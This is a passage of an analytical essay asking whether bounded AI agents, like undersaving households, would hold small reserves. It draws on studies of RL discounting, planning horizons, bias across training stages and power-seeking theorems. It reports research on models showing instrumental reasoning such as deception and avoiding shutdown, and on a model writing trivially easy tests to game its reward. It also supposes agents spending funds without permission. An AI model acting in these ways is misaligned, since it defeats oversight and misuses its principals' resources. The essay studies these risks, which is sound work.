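Reinforcement learning usually takes place in episodes, complete attempts at a task after which everything resets. If leftover money doesn't count toward the score, a reserve helps only if the agent might need it before the episode ends, and the best policy is to spend everything by the last step, as the households in Scholz and colleagues' model do at age 100. This training gives the agent no reason to want wealth that lasts beyond the episode. If the score includes final cash, as in several of the business simulations, the agent learns to accumulate money whether or not it will need any.

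Many reinforcement learning methods also discount rewards exponentially, which can shorten the horizon further. Suppose an agent can spend a unit of money now for a reward of 1 or save it for a need 300 steps away for a reward of 10.

| Discount factor per step | Weight on a reward 300 steps away | Value now of keeping the unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.74 | 7.4 |
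| 1 | 1 | 10 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent learns to spend the unit, even though keeping it would earn ten times as much. The developer's choice of discount factor produces this behaviour, but an observer might think the agent had copied human impatience from its training text.

*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) shows how sharp the change can be by comparing a planner that maximizes only reward with one that also values information it can use later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the second planner succeeded more often by 7 percentage points on one task and 22 on another. At 0.9, its advantage disappeared on both tasks because the later benefits of the information were discounted too heavily to matter. Gathering information isn't saving, but both involve giving up something now for a benefit later.

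Even with no discounting, training can misrepresent how common rare disasters are. If a disaster strikes one episode in a million, 100,000 training episodes will contain no disaster about 90% of the time (0.999999^100,000 ≈ 0.90). In the other 10% of cases, they will usually contain exactly one, which makes the disaster look ten times as common as it is.

If no disaster happens during training, the agent doesn't learn to keep a reserve, and training can make it stop keeping one if it already does. Suppose the agent starts out keeping a reserve in half of its attempts, and keeping one lowers its score by 0.1%. Under the simplified rule, it keeps one in fewer than 1% of attempts after about 5,000 rounds.

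Developers can add disasters to the training episodes. If they put a one-in-a-million disaster in one of every hundred episodes, they also need to give those episodes less weight, or the agent will prepare as if the disaster were 10,000 times as common as it is. This works only for disasters the developers have thought of. Pretraining may help with the others, since it includes text about floods, wars and bank failures that never occur in the episodes. In Hertwig and colleagues' experiment, people who read the odds and people who learned from samples made opposite errors, so a model that learns from both text and episodes could err in either direction.

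### When looking less far ahead works better

Some short planning horizons aren't mistakes, and training on results doesn't discourage them. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies agents that have to estimate how their environment works from limited data. A long plan combines many of these estimates, so small errors in each can lead to a plan that works only in the agent's imperfect model.

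They measure how far ahead an agent plans by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor it uses for planning. A factor of 0.99 gives a horizon of 100 steps. If the true horizon is 100, the planning horizon is h, and the largest reward per step is 1, their upper limit on the loss from a bad plan simplifies to

(100 − h) + 2eh²

where e measures how inaccurate the agent's model might be. The first term is the loss from ignoring distant rewards, and it shrinks as h grows. The second is the loss from trusting bad estimates, and it grows with h. If we treat e as fixed, the limit is lowest at h = 1/(4e), or at 100 if that is smaller. An agent with e = 0.01 should plan 25 steps ahead. Because e falls with the square root of the amount of data, four times as much data would halve e and extend the best horizon to 50 steps.

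This only limits how large the loss can be, but experiments on 1,000 randomly generated problems showed the same pattern. Although the true discount factor was 0.99, agents did best on average when they planned with a significantly lower one, and the best factor rose as they got more data. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found a similar trade-off for two other ways of keeping plans simple: more random exploration and a smaller set of possible policies.

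Limited computation has a similar effect. Jiang and colleagues also tested an agent that had an accurate simulator but could simulate only a limited number of possible futures before each decision. The agent performed best when it looked a moderate distance ahead, and the best distance grew as the number of simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000. So an agent short of data or computation can do better by ignoring the distant future. Training that rewards performance would keep it short-sighted until it had a better model or more computation. Whether it saves less depends on what it ignores, as in the earlier example of a saver whose plan left out her third period.

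Hyperbolic discounting can also be a sensible response to the environment. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) builds on Sozou (1998), who treated discounting as a response to the risk of not surviving to collect a reward. An agent with a known 1% chance of dying at each step should value a reward t steps away at 0.99ᵗ of its full size, which is exponential discounting.

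Suppose a robot doesn't know whether its chance of destruction is 1% at every step or 20% at every step, and both are equally likely. Delaying a reward from now to the next step lowers its value by 10.5%. Delaying it from step 20 to step 21 lowers it by only 1.3%, because a robot that has survived for 20 steps is almost certainly in the safer environment. The robot's discount rate is therefore lower for more distant rewards, as people's often is. When its uncertainty about the danger follows a particular distribution, Sozou's formula for the value of a reward after t steps is 1/(1 + kt), where k is the average danger.

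This robot doesn't have present bias, even though its discount curve looks like that of an agent that does. If it is still working at step 20, it will have learned that the environment is probably safe, and it will wait for the later reward as planned. An agent that restarted the same curve at every step would switch to the earlier reward, as people do.

Fedus and colleagues tested the idea in a simple world where an agent chooses one of several paths. Longer paths have larger rewards (4 for a path of 16 steps and 5 for one of 25, for example), and the danger changes from one episode to the next. An agent that discounted hyperbolically estimated the value of the paths with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 when using a single exponential discount factor. On Atari video games, an agent built on the same idea beat a strong standard agent in 14 of 19 games. But another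 agent did about as well by learning over many horizons while choosing its actions with exponential discounting, so hyperbolic choices weren't the reason for the improvement.

### Training that is short-sighted on purpose

Developers might want an agent to ignore the future for safety reasons. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose rewarding each action only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer thinks it will be later. The overseer has to judge this without seeing what happens.

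In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests so simple that almost any program would pass. With MONA, the model got no reward for making the next step easier, and its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

A reserve also helps only at a later step, so an agent trained this way will learn to build one only if the overseer's approval outweighs the immediate loss. In the worked example, saving 11.2 cuts today's spending from 100 to 88.8 and lowers today's logarithmic utility by 0.12, so the overseer must add more than 0.12 in approval for the agent to learn to save that amount. An overseer who worries too little about rare disasters will approve too little saving, and the agent will learn the human mistake from the reward.

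Farquhar and colleagues prove that their method removes the training incentive to control what happens at later steps, but they don't claim that the trained agent will be short-sighted. Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting the next word, yet models still write coherent paragraphs. Similarly, an agent could keep a far-sighted habit from pretraining even if the method doesn't reward it. The method may keep an agent from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, and Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for today's systems.

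### Economic biases before and after training

Several recent studies have looked for human biases at different stages of training. Rios-Sialer and colleagues measured low discount rates in current models but did not compare them with the same models before reinforcement learning, so their results don't show what training changed.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, investigated where biases come from by training two models on each other's instruction data, which teaches a model to follow requests. Across 32 biases, models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data. Instruction tuning still had an effect, but not always the same one. For example, people tend to give extra weight to guaranteed outcomes, and the original instruction tuning had strengthened this tendency in one model and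 reversed it in the other. The models were small by current standards, and the study didn't cover reinforcement learning.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, used a much larger dataset of almost 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychological experiments. Post-trained models almost always predicted these responses worse than their base models did. The gap averaged a small 0.14 standard deviations for reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems step by step. But for instruction-tuned Qwen models, it grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5.

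Binz and colleagues suggest that base models may capture human heuristics and biases, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them, which would support the argument that training removes human mistakes. But a model can become less like people without becoming more rational, and a model that predicts people's mistakes may not make them when it chooses for itself.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) found the opposite for choices under risk. It compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions. On simple lotteries, the post-trained models were the better predictors of people's choices about twice as often as the base models. In games with several rounds, such as bargaining, the base models predicted people better in 213 of 235 comparisons. The two studies may differ because Shapira and colleagues scored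 lottery predictions against the share of people choosing each option, whereas Binz and colleagues scored predictions of individual responses, including the erratic ones.

The effect of training also depends on what developers reward. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) rewarded models for predicting people's risky choices, and the models got better at it. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model better at predicting how people take risks, including the mistakes they make.

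Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, comes closer to measuring models' own biases. Seven models answered 30 business problems, each in a neutral version and a version with an irrelevant detail that tends to sway people. The score is the average change in the answer as a share of the scale's range, so a shift from option 6 to option 8 on an 11-point scale counts as 0.2.

The reasoning models were no less biased than the models they were paired with. DeepSeek's reasoning model had an average shift of 0.275, compared with 0.249 for its counterpart, and Qwen's had 0.301, compared with 0.287. These differences could easily be due to chance. For Claude and GPT-5.1, the same model was tested with reasoning on and off, so those comparisons aren't evidence about training.

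Most of the shifts weren't in the human direction. Only anchoring resembled the human bias. Loss aversion leaned the opposite way in all seven models, but with only five problems per bias, the reversal wasn't statistically reliable. If post-training did remove the human pattern, the models still seem to respond to irrelevant details. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help. Telling a model to restate the numbers in the problem reduced anchoring on all five relevant problems, though this result was also just short of statistical significance. It suggests that some of the error comes from attention rather than a lack of computation.

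None of these studies gave a model a saving problem before and after reinforcement learning. Researchers could do this with models whose developers release copies from each stage of training. They would give each copy the same saving problem twice, once with a safe income and once with a risky one, and check whether the difference in saving gets closer to the correct amount over the course of training.

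### Instrumental goals before and after training

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) studied a related question in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, using released copies of this kind. They tested OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model, at 16 points in its post-training. The model learned first from example responses, then from pairs of better and worse responses, and finally from reinforcement learning on problems such as maths and coding, where a program can check the answer.

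At each point, the model responded to the same 76 scenarios. In one, it is organising a climate conference that influential sceptics plan to attend, and it has to explain how it would handle them. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response showed instrumental reasoning, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown to achieve the goal. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the responses again as a check.

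| Point in training | Responses with instrumental reasoning | 95% interval | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| After example responses | 25.0% | 16–36% | 75% |
| After preferred responses | 38.2% | 28–49% | 64% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34–58% | 55% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13–32% | 78% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5–20% | 88% |

The final model showed less instrumental reasoning than the model trained only on example responses. Thirteen scenarios showed it in the earlier model but not the final one, and three showed the reverse. If both kinds of change were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time. The fall during reinforcement learning itself was larger, from 38.2% to 11.8%, because training on preferred responses had first raised the share. That rise is less certain, because the two judges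 agreed on barely half of the responses at the peak. In a larger model from the same family, the share fell from 35.5% after training on example responses to 22.4% in the final version.

Alparslan and colleagues also limited each response to 1,024 tokens. Reinforcement learning can lengthen a model's reasoning, so some responses from later in training may have hit the limit before reaching a plan, which would leave less for the judge to flag. Even if the model did write fewer plans that the judge would flag, that wouldn't prove its goals had changed.

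The scenarios cover shutdown, hacking, self-copying and several kinds of deception, but have no separate category for gathering money or other resources. Alparslan and colleagues point out that a score for correct maths or code gives a model little direct reason to acquire resources. Training in which an agent earns and spends money and is scored on its final balance would give it a strong one.

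## From undersaving households to AI systems: the argument premise by premise

The case for expecting limited AI systems to hold small reserves, because people do, has five premises:

1. People are bounded agents.
2. They hold too little precautionary wealth.
3. Their limits cause the shortfall.
4. AI systems have limits of the same kind.
5. Limits that lower people's reserves will also make AI systems accumulate less.

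The first premise is true. The second and third hold for some households and some kinds of money, and the last two need the most revision.

### Bounded people with thin reserves

Even people who are good with numbers misjudge facts that matter for saving. In *YOLO*, Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) found that young Americans underestimate their chances of survival and old Americans overestimate them. Half of the nearly 5,000 people they surveyed received the official odds for someone of about their age, but gave much the same answers as the rest. Heimer and colleagues also cite a survey in which engineering graduate students underestimated their chances of survival over short periods and overestimated them over long ones.

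The first premise is only a starting point for the argument. It is weak on its own, since people who save well have computational limits too, so the later premises have to establish which limits lower saving.

Most Americans near retirement in 1992 had at least as much wealth as a life-cycle model recommended, which counts against the second premise. A defender of the premise can reply that total wealth is the wrong measure, because much of it is in homes and pensions. Many households have little cash, and the drop in spending when unemployment benefits end suggests that some of them would have been better off with more. So the premise is reasonable if it is about the liquid savings of some working-age households. It doesn't hold for how people respond to risk, since people in experiments saved more when their income became riskier, and it fits many older people poorly.

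### Retirees who keep their wealth

Many retirees hardly touch their wealth, whereas in the simplest life-cycle model people start spending it when they retire and die with nothing. Bavafa, Mukherjee and Welch (2025), in *Asset decumulation in retirement*, followed Americans who turned 65 between 1995 and 2008. Twelve years later, the median person still had about 68% of their initial non-housing wealth, and nearly 40% of people had more than they started with. They sold stocks quickly but, unlike households with no liquid buffer, kept about three quarters of the money in their bank accounts.

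Keeping the money isn't necessarily a mistake. French, Jones and McGee (2023), in *Why Do Retired Households Draw Down Their Wealth So Slowly?*, review three reasons to keep it: insuring against a long life and medical bills, leaving money to heirs, and staying in one's own home. The medical risk is large. In any year, the 5% of older Americans with the highest medical bills account for almost half of the group's out-of-pocket medical spending. Differences in public health insurance can explain about a third of the gap between how fast Swedish and American retirees spend their wealth, as we would expect if Americans save partly as a precaution.

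These motives are hard to separate, because models that include a wish to leave bequests fit the wealth data about as well as models that don't. In *Why Do Couples and Singles Save During Retirement?*, De Nardi, French and colleagues estimate that medical costs matter most for single people with middle incomes, while bequests matter for couples and richer single people.

But some of the wealth does seem to come from error. An early version of *YOLO* gives the example of a 28-year-old man who has a 99.4% chance of surviving five years but thinks it is 92.8%. A 68-year-old with a 71.4% chance of reaching 78 thinks it is 82.4%. Suppose each has logarithmic utility and divides 100, his only income, between today and a later period he may not live to see.

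| Saver | Saves with the true odds | Saves with his own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 28 | 49.8 | 48.1 |
| Aged 68 | 41.7 | 45.2 |

The errors accumulate over a lifetime. When Heimer and colleagues put people's actual beliefs into a life-cycle model, the young saved 26% less and retirees drew down their wealth 27% more slowly than in a model that used the true odds.

They suggest that both errors arise because people focus on the causes of death they find easiest to imagine. The young think of plane crashes and other rare events, while the old think of normal ageing. Giving too much weight to a rare disaster lowers saving here, because savings are no use to someone who dies early. An AI agent that overestimated its chance of being shut down would have a similar reason to save too little.

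Difficulty with calculation may also keep retirees from spending. *Retirees Spend More With Lifetime Income* (Blanchett and Finke, 2025), published by an annuity-industry group, argues that working out how much to withdraw from savings is so complex that people may spend less than they should. Blanchett and Finke's related paper, *Retirees Spend Lifetime Income, Not Savings* (2025), finds that retirees spend about 80% of income that is guaranteed for life but only about half of their other available savings. A cautious person who calculates perfectly could also behave this way, because her pension will arrive next month however much she spends now, while spending her savings leaves less for later.

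Bavafa and colleagues find that people who understand finance spend their wealth more slowly, the opposite of what we would expect if complexity were the main reason for slow spending. Median wealth fell by 23% among people who answered all three standard financial literacy questions correctly and by 45% among the rest. The comparison is imperfect because the first group was richer and may have expected to live longer, and the study included only people who survived the full twelve years. Knowing how inflation works also doesn't mean someone can solve the withdrawal problem. But the result makes it hard to blame slow spending simply on poor calculation.

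Older people's behaviour rules out a general law that bounded agents save too little, because the same kind of mistaken belief can lower a person's saving at 28 and raise it at 68.

### Are the limits to blame?

The third premise has rival explanations, such as impatience and public support, in which people calculate correctly. Medicaid, the American health programme for people with little money, pays for nursing-home care only once a patient has few assets left. Suppose a woman faces a possible nursing-home bill of $60,000. If she has saved $5,000, she pays that and Medicaid covers the other $55,000, whereas it covers the whole bill if she has saved nothing. Saving for this bill gains her nothing unless she wants better care than Medicaid provides.

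French and colleagues think that such programmes could help explain why low-income retirees have so little wealth. The direct evidence is mixed. Some studies find that the programmes reduce saving, and others find no effect. French and colleagues point out that a change in saving takes years to show up in wealth, so short studies could miss it.

Present bias doesn't belong clearly in either category, because better forecasters would no longer be naive about their own bias but might still want to spend.

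The defender's best reply is the study of survival beliefs, which isolates an error and calculates how much it reduces saving among the young. But the 26% comes from a model, so we don't know that real young people would save that much more if they knew their odds of survival. The research on retirement plans also suggests that some people save little because they never get round to choosing. Limits therefore cause part of the shortfall. We can't say how large a part, because each study examines one cause in different people, so their results can't be added together.

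### Limits that AI systems may share

An AI agent can make some of the same errors as people without having anything like a human mind. It may have to forecast its costs from little data, and its training may never have included a disaster. But either limit could also lead it to hold larger reserves.

| Limit | How an AI agent might have it | Lowers reserves if | Raises reserves if |
|---|---|---|---|
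| Noisy forecasts | It estimates future costs from a few examples | It starts out expecting small bills | It starts out expecting large bills, or treats its own error as a risk |
| Unseen disasters | No disaster happened during training | It treats what it hasn't seen as impossible | It allows for events it hasn't seen |
| Short horizon | Its training discounts later rewards heavily | Its largest needs come later | Its largest income comes later |
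| Inattention to risk | It plans on average income | The risk it ignores is a loss of income | It ignores help that would arrive in a crisis |

The first column is the strongest part of the comparison. These limits come from having to act on incomplete information, so there is no reason to think only biological agents have them.

Training may not remove these limits, because a system that excels at everything its developers tested could still fail to prepare for disasters that its training left out and for needs that arise after scoring ends.

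A harder problem for the fourth premise is that current models' choices about money don't look like those of undersaving households. GPT-5.2 advised people to build up large reserves and then leave them alone, which is closer to how retirees behave. For the argument to work, an AI system must share a limit with people and also respond to it as undersaving people do.

### What households have that an AI agent may lack

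The most important difference is what an agent gives up by saving. A household that saves $100 goes without $100 of food, heating or holidays. In the two-period model, this sacrifice is u′(y₁ − s), the value of one more unit of spending today.

Now suppose an AI agent has a budget of 100 units for a job that needs 40. If it gets no benefit from spending the other 60, today's side of the equation is zero for those units, and even a tiny chance of needing them later justifies keeping them. The agent could therefore respond very weakly to risk and still hold more than half of its budget, which an observer who expected it to behave like a household would not predict.

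An agent that has to gather resources uses time, steps or computing power to do so. Suppose it has 100 steps for a job that takes 90, and it can earn one unit of money with each spare step. It could use all 10 spare steps to earn 10 units, but then it would have no steps left if something went wrong. Keeping the 10 steps free might be the better precaution. A researcher who looked only at the agent's money would then miss its reserve of steps.

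Bodily temptation has no clear counterpart in AI systems either. The thirsty students in the cola experiment overspent because they could drink at once. A language model that chooses $40 now over $46 later has no thirst to satisfy, and it may be copying the way people answer such questions. If an agent has copied this habit thoroughly enough to act on it, it will save just as little as people with the habit do. But further training could then change the habit without making the agent any better at calculating.

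People also can't buy a larger working memory, although they can hire an adviser. An AI agent may be able to buy more computing power, which is a way of accumulating resources. Suppose an agent loses 10 units on average to bad forecasts, and each doubling of its computing power halves that loss. The first doubling costs 4 units and saves 5, so the agent should buy it. The second costs 8 and saves only 2.5, so the agent should not buy it. Up to a point, then, a shortage of computation gives the agent a reason to acquire more, which is the opposite of what the fifth premise predicts.

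Tarsney generalizes this idea. He treats better thinking as a way to get more information from the evidence one already has, and free information never removes an option, because an agent can always ignore it. Computing power isn't free, so the agent still has to compare its price with its value. It also has to know that its forecasts are poor.

Finally, public pensions, emergency aid and relatives often protect households from the results of saving too little. An AI agent might have no such protection. Running out of money would then end its task, and a reserve suited to a household could be far too small. If its user instead tops up the budget whenever it runs low, the best reserve is close to zero. A test of an agent's caution therefore needs to specify what happens when the money runs out.

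### Precaution and direct use

An AI system with a weak precautionary motive could still gather a lot. Suppose an agent needs 1,000 units of computing power for an experiment and wants another 50 in case a run fails. It would gather only about 5% less if it stopped taking precautions. A delivery agent that needs 10 units of resources for fuel and wants another 30 for breakdowns would gather 75% less. The fifth premise is therefore plausible for the delivery agent but hardly matters for the agent running the experiment.

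People hold wealth for several reasons too. Saving for medical costs in old age, including costs people fully expect, accounts for 13.5% of American wealth in one estimate that French and colleagues cite. Bequests account for about 30% in another. An AI agent would have a rough counterpart to the bequest motive if its goal concerned what happens after it stops running.

Some goals also have no stopping point. An agent that wants to prove as many theorems as possible can use any extra computing power to prove more, so it has reason to want more even if it doesn't fear a shortage. Weak precaution would change how the agent divides its resources between current work and a reserve, but might not change how much it tries to get.

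Thin reserves can also cause problems. A household with no savings may take out a payday loan when the car breaks down. An AI agent with no reserve might respond to an unexpected bill by abandoning its task, asking its user for money or using funds without permission. Developers who worry about AI systems taking resources therefore can't assume that an agent with no reserve is safer.

The strongest support for the fifth premise comes from short planning horizons, which can weaken the motive to gather resources both for direct use and for emergencies. Suppose a machine costs 10 and earns 1 per step. An agent that looks 8 steps ahead won't buy it, but one that looks 20 steps ahead will. If agents plan further ahead as they become more capable, they will find more such investments worth making.

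### From useful means to the pursuit of power

Thorstad separates three claims that people tend to run together when they argue that AI systems will seek power:

- Some means would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means.
- They are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Undersaving households illustrate the gap between the first claim and the second. Thorstad doesn't rob a bank because his other values rule it out, but people can also fail to pursue a useful means without any such conflict. A worker may plan to raise her pension contributions and never do it, even though she has no competing principle and would agree that the money would help her. This doesn't refute the second claim, since she may well spend forty years earning a salary. It shows that an agent can pursue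 money in general and still neglect a particular reason for having it.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a mathematical argument for power-seeking that doesn't assume agents choose well, so it might seem to avoid this problem. In its Pac-Man example, a ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left. If he goes right, he survives and can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose an agent values the three outcomes at 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Only two of the six possible orders rank death highest, so most of them lead the agent to stay alive. An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random also survives two times out of three.

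Turner and Tadepalli prove that this kind of tendency appears in any "retargetable" decision procedure, even if the agent isn't optimal. Roughly, a procedure is retargetable if, whenever a setting leads the agent to choose the smaller set of outcomes, changing that setting would lead it to choose the larger set. This is a serious objection to the fifth premise, because a limited agent could still tend to keep its options open.

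But the result depends on what the agent is choosing among. Suppose an agent can buy one of two tools today, or keep its money and choose from four other tools tomorrow. If it considers all six tools and is equally likely to prefer any of them, it keeps its money two times out of three. If it can't plan past today, it can only buy the first tool, buy the second or keep its money. If it is equally likely to prefer any of these options, it keeps its money one time out of three. So by the same method of counting, a short horizon reverses the tendency to keep money.

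Turner and Tadepalli also point out that their result doesn't cover some agents, such as one that always takes the same action whatever its settings. They speculate that learning algorithms will become more retargetable as they become more useful. If so, the tendency to keep options open should grow with capability, and a limited system may show less of it.

Thorstad doubts that counting states tells us much about what an agent will do. He criticises an earlier theorem in which Turner and colleagues treat shutdown as a single dead end and conclude that most ways of rearranging an agent's values favour avoiding it. He imagines replacing the dead end with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave once it enters. Because Dreamland contains so many states, the same counting implies that most agents would tend to go there. If that seems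 wrong because the states are so alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour.

He also argues that an agent acts on the values it has, not on the same values reassigned to different outcomes. If someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, a single accident wouldn't swap the two. Values don't come out of training at random either, so we need to know how developers trained a system before we can say what it is likely to pursue or how large a reserve it will keep.

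One of Tarsney's examples shows why his argument can't always predict an agent's choice. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and has two options. It can rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely, or it can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

| Agent | Chance of a good outcome if it rules one out | Chance if it raises one to 1/2 |
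|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (only one outcome is bad) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (only one outcome is good) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst case, much like a precautionary saver, while the other wants a better chance at the one thing it values. Ranking the two options by power would not predict both agents' choices. A weak precautionary motive would therefore matter more for some goals than for others.

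The prediction is stronger when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome it wanted. Tarsney argues that this would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless they already expected to do very well without it or would lose too much by trying. He thinks the usefulness of power may be little help in predicting what AI systems will do in a world with many powerful actors, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options.

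Undersaving is little reassurance in the first of these situations. An agent that could get nearly anything it wanted would have a direct use for power, whether or not it worried about emergencies. Computational limits could still keep it from noticing the opportunity or planning well enough to take it, but better planning would remove that protection.
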